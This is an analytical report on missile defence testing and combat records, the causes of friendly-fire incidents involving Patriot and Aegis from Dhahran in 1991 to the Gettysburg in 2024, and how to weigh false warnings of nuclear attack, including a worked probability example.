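According to the latest assessment, more models are accredited and the agency now rehearses its ground tests to catch integration problems early. However, in fiscal 2024 the agency withdrew funding for a digital simulation it had been building of the whole missile defence system, and it had not restored the funding a year later. DOT&E maintains that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. The office also rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 for lack of flight-test resources. The agency has since funded one new test ship and part of a second,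 but it does not expect them to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031, after the 2028 deadline for the first stage of Golden Dome.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar weakness in testing of the next interceptor. Its *Missile Defense* (2024) reports that the Missile Defense Agency was using simulations that did not fully represent how crews would use the interceptor. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first large-scale tests were meant to validate command software and new links between sensors and weapons. Starting there is sensible because earlier US systems failed to communicate, and these tests directly check what the Eastport panel wanted to infer from tests of the parts. But getting a message to the right launcher in time is not evidence that the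 interceptor will choose the warhead over a decoy.

An intruder who corrupted shared tracking data could defeat every interceptor at once, and DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against such a cyberattack in realistic conditions.

### What combat adds

Combat removes some of the artificiality of testing. The enemy chooses when to attack and how many missiles to fire, and the defender has no say in how those missiles are designed. Since 2024, Iranian and Houthi attacks have tested US and Israeli defences under these conditions more than any test programme could.

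| System | Use in combat | Official US assessment | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Two destroyers fired at Iranian missiles heading for Israel in April 2024, the first combat use of its SM-3 interceptor; destroyers engaged Iranian missiles again in fiscal 2025 | Successful engagements in April 2024 | Some types of missile and sizes of attack |
| THAAD | Defence of Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles in fiscal 2025 | Demonstrated capability | More complex engagements and larger attacks |
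| Patriot | Iranian salvo at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 | "Some capability" against several missiles at once | The testing office cannot see the Army's performance data |

These assessments come from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, including its previous annual assessment. The public versions omit how many missiles the enemy fired, how many the defences engaged and how many they stopped, so an outsider can't calculate a success rate from them. Further detail is in classified reports. For Patriot, DOT&E can't calculate a success rate either.

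Combat has partly replaced testing for THAAD. The Missile Defense Agency advertises a perfect intercept record for the system. Its first combat intercept came in January 2022, when the United Arab Emirates used it against a Houthi missile attack. But according to DOT&E, no flight test had used a THAAD interceptor since fiscal 2019, and the next was not due until fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, the agency kept changing the software, partly in response to combat. DOT&E wants proper operational tests of those updates.

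The same battle can produce several success rates, so the rates that governments announce need careful reading. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles, of which 30 are heading for open ground. The defence ignores those, fires 140 interceptors at the other 70 missiles and stops 63. It has stopped 90 percent of the missiles it engaged and 63 percent of those the enemy fired, while 45 percent of its interceptors destroyed a target. Iron Dome also ignores rockets heading for open ground, so its published rates normally refer only to rockets that threatened something. None of these rates includes friendly aircraft that a defence shoots down by mistake.

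After Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel's military said the defenders had stopped 99 percent of them. That figure combined slow drones with ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. It also combined interceptions by Arrow, Israel's defence against longer-range ballistic missiles, with those by US warships and several countries' fighter aircraft. If 100 of 300 weapons were ballistic missiles, and all three weapons that got through were ballistic missiles, the rate for ballistic missiles would be 97 percent, but nobody could work out the rate for Arrow alone from these figures.

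A military that announces an interception rate has good radar data but also an obvious interest in a high number, while the attacker wants a low one. Independent analysts can count craters, but a crater may mark a missile that the defence missed or one that was deliberately let through. Wilkening's low estimate for Patriot in 1991 is a reason to treat early figures from any war as provisional.

### From regional battles to a nuclear attack

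Some of this experience applies to a larger war. Satellites detected real launches, and the US command network passed missile data between distant units under pressure, for which DOT&E gives it credit. Golden Dome will depend on similar connections. Hit-to-kill interceptors also destroyed missiles that the interceptors' designers had never had in a laboratory, which weakens any claim that the method works only in scripted tests.

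Differences in missile range limit the comparison. A ballistic missile fired from Iran at Israel reaches roughly 4 kilometres a second, compared with about 7 for an ICBM, so a defence against ICBMs has to handle much higher closing speeds. The regional systems have been demonstrated against missiles with ranges under 4,000 kilometres, and none of the combat in the table involved Ground-based Midcourse Defense.

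Decoys are a bigger problem, because Russia and China have had decades to develop them. A major power could also attack the defence itself. The Office of Technology Assessment considered nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapons a significant threat to all three planned phases of SDI. It thought a first-phase system might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them, allowing for countermeasures and the size of the Soviet force.

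In a regional war, a defence can also miss some missiles without catastrophic results. Stopping 90 of 100 conventionally armed missiles would be an excellent result, even though the other ten may each wreck a building or crater a runway. If the 100 missiles carried nuclear warheads and were aimed at cities, the same rate could mean ten destroyed cities.

Regional defenders can also learn between attacks. The Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real battles has led to changes in software and tactics, and a crew that performs badly one night can do better the next. Parnas thought software needed this cycle of use and correction. A large nuclear attack might be over in less than an hour, leaving little time for such corrections.

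Counting engagements overstates the evidence they provide. If a hundred interceptors succeed on one night, that is a hundred trials of the interceptor but only one trial of whether a shared cause, such as a software error or an unfamiliar decoy, will disable them all. After five battles without such a collapse, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the chance of one in the next similar battle is 45 percent. Few people who work on these systems would put the risk nearly that high. They may be right, but most of their confidence has to come from what they believed before the battles.

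## What went wrong when automated air defences were used in war?

Inquiries into single disasters are better evidence of why a defence fails than interception rates are, because investigators can compare what a crew believed with what its equipment recorded. Most of the best-documented disasters involved friendly or civilian aircraft, but they matter for missile defence because the systems responsible were mainly Patriot and Aegis, which defend against both aircraft and missiles.

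### Dhahran, 1991

Patriot's designers meant it to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery (one radar, a control station and several launchers) to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US Army instead kept batteries in fixed positions during the Gulf War. The Army used them against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

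To track a Scud, Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would be when the radar next scanned, and processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud; otherwise it treated the first detection as a false alarm.

The prediction depended on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But computers work in binary, and one tenth has no finite binary form, just as one third has no finite decimal form:

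0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The number it used was therefore too small by 0.1 × 2^−20, so each tick of the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and the error grew to

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
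|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. GAO's figure of 687 metres for the shift implies a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, but the radar would still have searched in the wrong place.

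The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't explain the failure by itself. The computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the total time since the system started. If the software converts both times with the same slightly inaccurate number, almost all of the error cancels. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

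The error stopped cancelling because programmers had partly corrected it. While adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the clock's time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a time converted by the old method from one converted by the new method, which left the full error of 0.3433 seconds in the result. If the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere, the clock error would have been harmless. Parnas had warned that modules that work well separately can interact in such unexpected ways.

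On 25 February 1991, one of the batteries protecting Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper based on earlier investigations and press reports, its operators were expecting a Scud because another unit had tracked the missile heading towards them. Their screens showed no sign of it, so they did not fire. The missile hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and injuring 98. Requiring a human to approve each shot can prevent mistaken launches, but it doesn't help when the system fails to propose a shot that is needed.

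The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but officials did not make that calculation. They assumed nobody ran a battery that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

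The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Programmers had taken five days to produce it, and delivery took another ten. Saǧlam reports that the cassettes carrying it did not have the highest delivery priority. The Army might have found the fault sooner with data from its own batteries, but American commanders, unlike Israeli commanders, had decided against using portable recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

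The clock error left no chance of stopping the Scud, but even a working radar might not have saved the soldiers. Crews normally fired two interceptors at each Scud. At Wilkening's estimate of Patriot's kill probability in that war, 0.09 to 0.25 per interceptor, two independent shots would have stopped the missile between 17 and 44 percent of the time.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

At Dhahran, the computer lost track of an incoming missile. Three years earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter, although the ship's computer had accurate data about it.

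The US Navy developed Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles, to protect aircraft carriers from large Soviet air and missile attacks in the open ocean. In July 1988 the Aegis-equipped USS Vincennes was operating in and around the narrow Strait of Hormuz, beneath civilian air routes. It was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats on 3 July when Iran Air 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

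The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew in the control room came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 descending towards them and gaining speed. One operator had reported a military code. Navy investigators later concluded that he had probably left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it picked up another aircraft's signal. The ship broadcast warnings, but many went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain authorised the firing of two missiles, which killed everyone on board.

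Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. His report attributed the errors largely to stress and to people unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected. It did not recommend disciplining the captain, who had acted on what his crew told him.

Aegis may have met its specification, but nobody had fully validated that specification for a crew trying to identify one aircraft during a gunfight. The large screens in the control room did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator had to read its altitude as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings. The Navy's review recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens. The mistake was also avoidable with the information available. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged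 the same aircraft not to be a threat.

### Two aircraft lost to Patriot, 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had greatly improved Patriot's ability to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot's software also looked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals and can destroy a battery if its crew hesitates.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no answer. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

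The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings appeared in 2004, identified several causes of the shootdown. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, rather than the specific threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not check the track against the wider air picture. The board thought the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had probably failed without its crew noticing. Patriot crews had also learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board believed that if this Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

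On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In his book on autonomous weapons, former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that the unit had left the system in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby to keep a person in the loop. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system fired without a separate order. By Scharre's account, the officer had meant only to prepare for a possible shot, and the unit had not understood that readying the launchers would let the system fire on its own.

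The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in 2005. The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, a problem that earlier exercises had revealed, and that batteries had too little information about the aircraft around them. Patriot's operating procedures were also largely automatic and suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war almost everything in the sky was friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The board recommended giving operators more control.

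### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles.

Modern American aircraft use an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 5. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* describes its purpose as identifying friendly craft positively and securely. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment at either end may have failed.

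The Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment. Link 16, the network aircraft use to report their positions, was also unreliable and had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its main radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier ended up labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

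The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working. They mistook the two jets for cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing. Early on 22 December local time, the ship fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

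The Navy released its investigation a year later. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They placed most of the blame on the captain, judging his decision wrong given all the information available to him.

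The summary's emphasis on people leaves out the faults in the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The sailors on watch did not know that their ship's IFF was faulty, because reports of the failures had not been properly passed up the chain of command. A crew can reasonably be expected to doubt its equipment, but this is much harder when nobody has told them which part is faulty.

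Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made a stronger accusation before the Navy published its findings. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he claimed that the Navy had not told the ship about serious faults in the software it received. He wrote that these faults sometimes blocked IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and messages from operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He said that one such operator had recognised the jet but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck. The Navy's later statements support him about the IFF problem, and investigators also mentioned a Link 16 fault. The published findings do not confirm that anyone withheld information from the ship, though the Navy removed much of the report before releasing it.

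Eyer also wrote that the Gettysburg's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If so, the safeguard may have worked as specified that night and still allowed the shots, because no reply arrived to block them.

### Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official statement from the US command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and early rumours were that a missile battery on the ground had shot them down.

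The *Wall Street Journal* soon reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. According to Ukrainska Pravda's account of that report, *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before, and one had killed six US service members at a port. Kuwaiti officials were on edge when their radar detected approaching aircraft. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* noted that US Central Command had not confirmed the pilot's role.

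Congressional researchers have since listed all three losses as friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), but that classification does not explain why the shots were fired. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* found the incident especially hard to explain because the aircraft were close enough for the pilot to see them. None of these reports attributes the decision to fire to an automated system, so on present evidence the case should not count as a failure of automation. It suggests that a person expecting an attack can make the same mistake as the crew of the Vincennes with much less automation involved.

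### Sorting the causes

The other five incidents had causes of several kinds, and most of them had more than one.

| Incident | Arithmetic | Specification | Identification | Training | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Inconsistent time conversions | Designers expected a few hours of running | Computer rejected a real missile | Crews had no limit on running time | Vague warning, slow delivery |
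| Vincennes | None found | Large screens lacked altitude trend | Crew believed a false military code | People saw the attack they expected | Captain acted on false reports |
| Tornado | None found | Missile criteria too broad | No IFF reply | Crews learned to trust the system | Battery cut off from the wider picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None reported | Automatic mode could fire once launchers were ready | Computer took a jet for a ballistic missile | Crews learned to trust the system | Order had an unintended effect |
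| Gettysburg | None reported | Lost IFF reply looked like no reply | Friendly jets labelled "unknown" | Little practice with the group | No ceasefire order for almost five minutes |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Vincennes displays could count as a training problem if a better-prepared crew would have read the altitude correctly. Investigators may also prefer to blame a captain rather than software, because a navy can replace a captain within weeks but would have to correct the software on dozens of ships. Eyer suspected that the Navy tended to hold one commander responsible to avoid questions about wider failures.

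Mathematical proof is best suited to finding errors in arithmetic. An attempt to prove that every part of Patriot's program converted time in the same way would have exposed the places that the programmers missed. But arithmetic was a known cause of only one of the five incidents. A proof that the Tornado matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile would have confirmed the mistake, because the criteria were wrong.

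Identification failed in every case, but for different reasons. The most useful safeguard would be a second source of information that does not fail along with the first. The Tornado's IFF gave no response, and the battery had no link to anyone who might have recognised the aircraft. On the Gettysburg, IFF and Link 16 were both unreliable, so neither could make up for the other.

### The attacks that the same systems stopped

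Inquiries usually follow disasters, so a list of cases drawn from them exaggerates how often automated defences go wrong. The error rate also depends heavily on the comparison used, as Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war shows. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five of these eleven targets was friendly. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

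The first figure is closer to what a battery commander needs when judging whether the next target is really a missile, while the second is what a pilot needs when deciding whether to fly near a battery. Neither figure includes the soldiers whom the nine missiles might have killed.

The Gettysburg's error also came during a long and largely successful defence. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart from the Navy's investigation cited by Air Force Times. Fortune (2024) reported that American warships and aircraft had destroyed several Houthi drones and an anti-ship cruise missile before the shootdown.

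In some of these attacks, the crew had almost no time to think. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024). Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and can search, track and shoot without further orders. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. If the crew had switched off automatic firing to protect friendly aircraft, they would have had those six seconds to identify the missile and shoot it down themselves.

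People can also die when a crew holds its fire. In May 1987, about a year before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby, and the crew never fired at the missiles. A firing rule strict enough to have prevented the shooting down of Iran Air 655 might have made deaths like those on the Stark more likely, unless crews also had better ways to identify aircraft.

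It is hard to say how many lives automation has saved. Some of the Houthi weapons would have missed anyway, and fighter aircraft or crews working manually stopped others. Public records also omit many of automation's near misses. Investigators found that the Gettysburg had targeted a third F/A-18 without firing at it, which outsiders would probably never have heard about if the ship had not already shot down another jet that night.

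## How do false warnings of missile attack arise, and how should they be weighed?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg mistook harmless aircraft for attackers. Officers who watch for nuclear attack can make the same kind of mistake, and the consequences could be far worse. Under launch on warning, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. No false warning has led to a launch, but four alarms between 1979 and 1995 are documented well enough to study.

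### November 1979: test data on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed signs of a mass Soviet launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that earlier false warnings had not resembled an all-out attack, but this one did because it came from a test scenario.

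According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers somehow passed its data into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House papers, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explains the false alarm to President Carter. Satellites and radars sent data to the command posts directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. By Brown's account, they rejected the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's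 *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for this and three minutes for the run of test data.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had. Brown had an interest in reassuring him. However, the National Security Archive, which is more critical of the Pentagon, also lists only the fighters and the command aircraft for that day.

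### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

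*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which give different times for some events.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | The duty controller there orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
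| 3 | NORAD reports that its sensors have detected nothing |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference call of the command posts |
| 24 | The duty officer turns it into a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
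| 29 | NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |

Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the alarm lasted 32 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight. The senators accepted that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident. The 2023 reconstruction finds this too generous, because none of the official reports addressed why the incident could not have ended much earlier, or why ending it required a conference at that level.

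Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false messages returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, and lifted its alert 13 minutes after the conference call ended. The chip may not fully explain the false messages, because Brown told Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests. Random 2s also don't explain the 9,000 missiles that one command post's display briefly showed on 28 May.

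Officials disagreed about how serious the alarms were. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators meant the launch of weapons, which would still have required orders from the president and others. GAO's phrase could also cover aircraft taking off.

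A well-known story about these alarms probably has the wrong date. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that a telephone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reporting 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* has that alarm starting shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits better, because the hour is about right and the 200 and 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen that night add up to 2,220, close to Gates's 2,200.

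### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites at a bunker south of Moscow. His computers reported that the United States had launched one ICBM, then four more. Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Petrov therefore had to judge whether the launches were real about 15 minutes before any radar could confirm them.

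Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely cause. The satellites viewed US missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were lined up, and high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, but the following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite with a different view of the same fields, which would be a natural response to such a fault.

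Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Accounts of Petrov's role differ. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while others say he telephoned his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. The larger disagreement is about whether he prevented a war. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide. Sceptics reply that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and that Soviet plans were to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil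 before launching anything. If they are right, Petrov made a brave and correct judgement, but someone else would probably have caught the error. Their argument depends on Soviet leaders following those plans at a time when they feared a Western attack.

### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars could not distinguish it from a Trident, the missile US submarines carry. Its first two stages fell away below the radars' horizon, and the burnt-out third stage trailed behind it as a Trident's discarded first stage would. It also shed its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident.

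The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russian radars before the main attack. According to Forden and colleagues, Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them.

President Boris Yeltsin helped assess the alarm, but Russia has never released the official details. Forden and colleagues infer that Russian satellites watching the US missile fields detected no launches, which made a coordinated attack unlikely. Russia could not check for Tridents in the Pacific in the same way, which may explain why its leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Some Western analysts treated the episode as a possible failure of Russian command,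 while Russian experts said it proved that their system worked.

Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with only a few missiles is less safe than it seems, because an attack designed to blind radars might begin with just one. An officer following the rule would have dismissed this rocket at once.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that real attacks come at a rate of 0.001 a year and always trigger the alarm, while serious false alarms come at 0.2 a year. In a thousand years there would be about 200 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

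0.001 / (0.001 + 0.2) ≈ 0.5%.

If a second sensor always detects a real attack and has an independent 1 percent chance of agreeing with a false alarm, it would confirm only two of the 200 false alarms, and one in three confirmed alarms would be real. But if a shared cause raises the chance of false agreement to 50 percent, the second sensor would confirm 100 false alarms, and only about 1 percent of confirmed alarms would be real.

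In a crisis, real attacks are more likely. The last column of the table assumes they are a hundred times more likely, while false alarms stay at 0.2 a year.

| Evidence | Chance the attack is real, in calm times | Chance the attack is real, in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.5% | 33% |
| A second sensor agrees, independent 1% error | 33% | 98% |
| A second sensor agrees, 50% error from a shared cause | 1% | 50% |

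The same warning on a screen can therefore justify very different beliefs in a quiet month and in a crisis. In a crisis, a leader who wrongly believes that the two sensors are independent would be nearly certain of an attack when the chance is even.

In 1979 and 1980 the other sensors did not confirm the warnings, which was the officers' strongest evidence that they were false. Suppose the second sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks and correctly reports nothing in 99 percent of false alarms. In a crisis, if it reports nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 33 percent to about 2.5 percent. This inference holds only if the sensor was in a position to detect the missiles. Forden and colleagues cite an estimate that, by the late 1990s, Russia's satellites could watch the US missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. For the rest of the day, Russian leaders could not have treated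 the lack of a satellite detection as evidence against an attack.

Petrov's reasoning fits the same calculation. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms show five, then a display of five missiles lowers the probability that an attack is real during a crisis from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Officers could not reason this way in 1979, because the display looked like the attack they had trained for.

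The right response to a warning also depends on whether leaders can undo it. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent to send bomber crews to their aircraft, and on these numbers that is reasonable even in calm times, when there would be 200 needless alerts for each useful one. But if a president launched nuclear missiles whenever the chance of an attack was 98 percent, one launch in fifty would start a war by mistake.

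### Why nobody knows these numbers

No nuclear attack has happened since the United States began using early-warning radars around 1960, so the rate of attack is unknown. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, 66 years without an attack are compatible with any constant rate up to about 4.5 percent a year. At that rate, with an average of one false alarm every five years, an alarm would have about an 18 percent chance of being real. If the rate of attack were 0.01 percent a year, the chance would be 0.05 percent.

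The rate of false alarms depends on which events count as alarms. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. Only four events in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, or about 2.7 a year. One was a Soviet training launch whose path briefly seemed to lead to the United States, and another was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. No event had ever led to a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president.

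The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not count false messages from its own computers, though it thought there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for decades.

The chance that two sensors share a cause of error is the hardest number to estimate. A careful analyst in 1978 might have thought of sunlight and satellite debris, but not of a test program that fed data to the live screens.

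Barrett, Baum and Hostetler attempted a fuller calculation in 2013. They modelled how often false alarms and US-Russian crises occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm. They used ranges instead of single values for uncertain inputs, and their highest estimate of the yearly risk of war was more than a hundred times their lowest.

### Do extra safeguards make a warning system safer?

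The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are "normal" because they should be expected in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for anyone to step in. Each added safeguard is another part and may create new ways for the system to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons.

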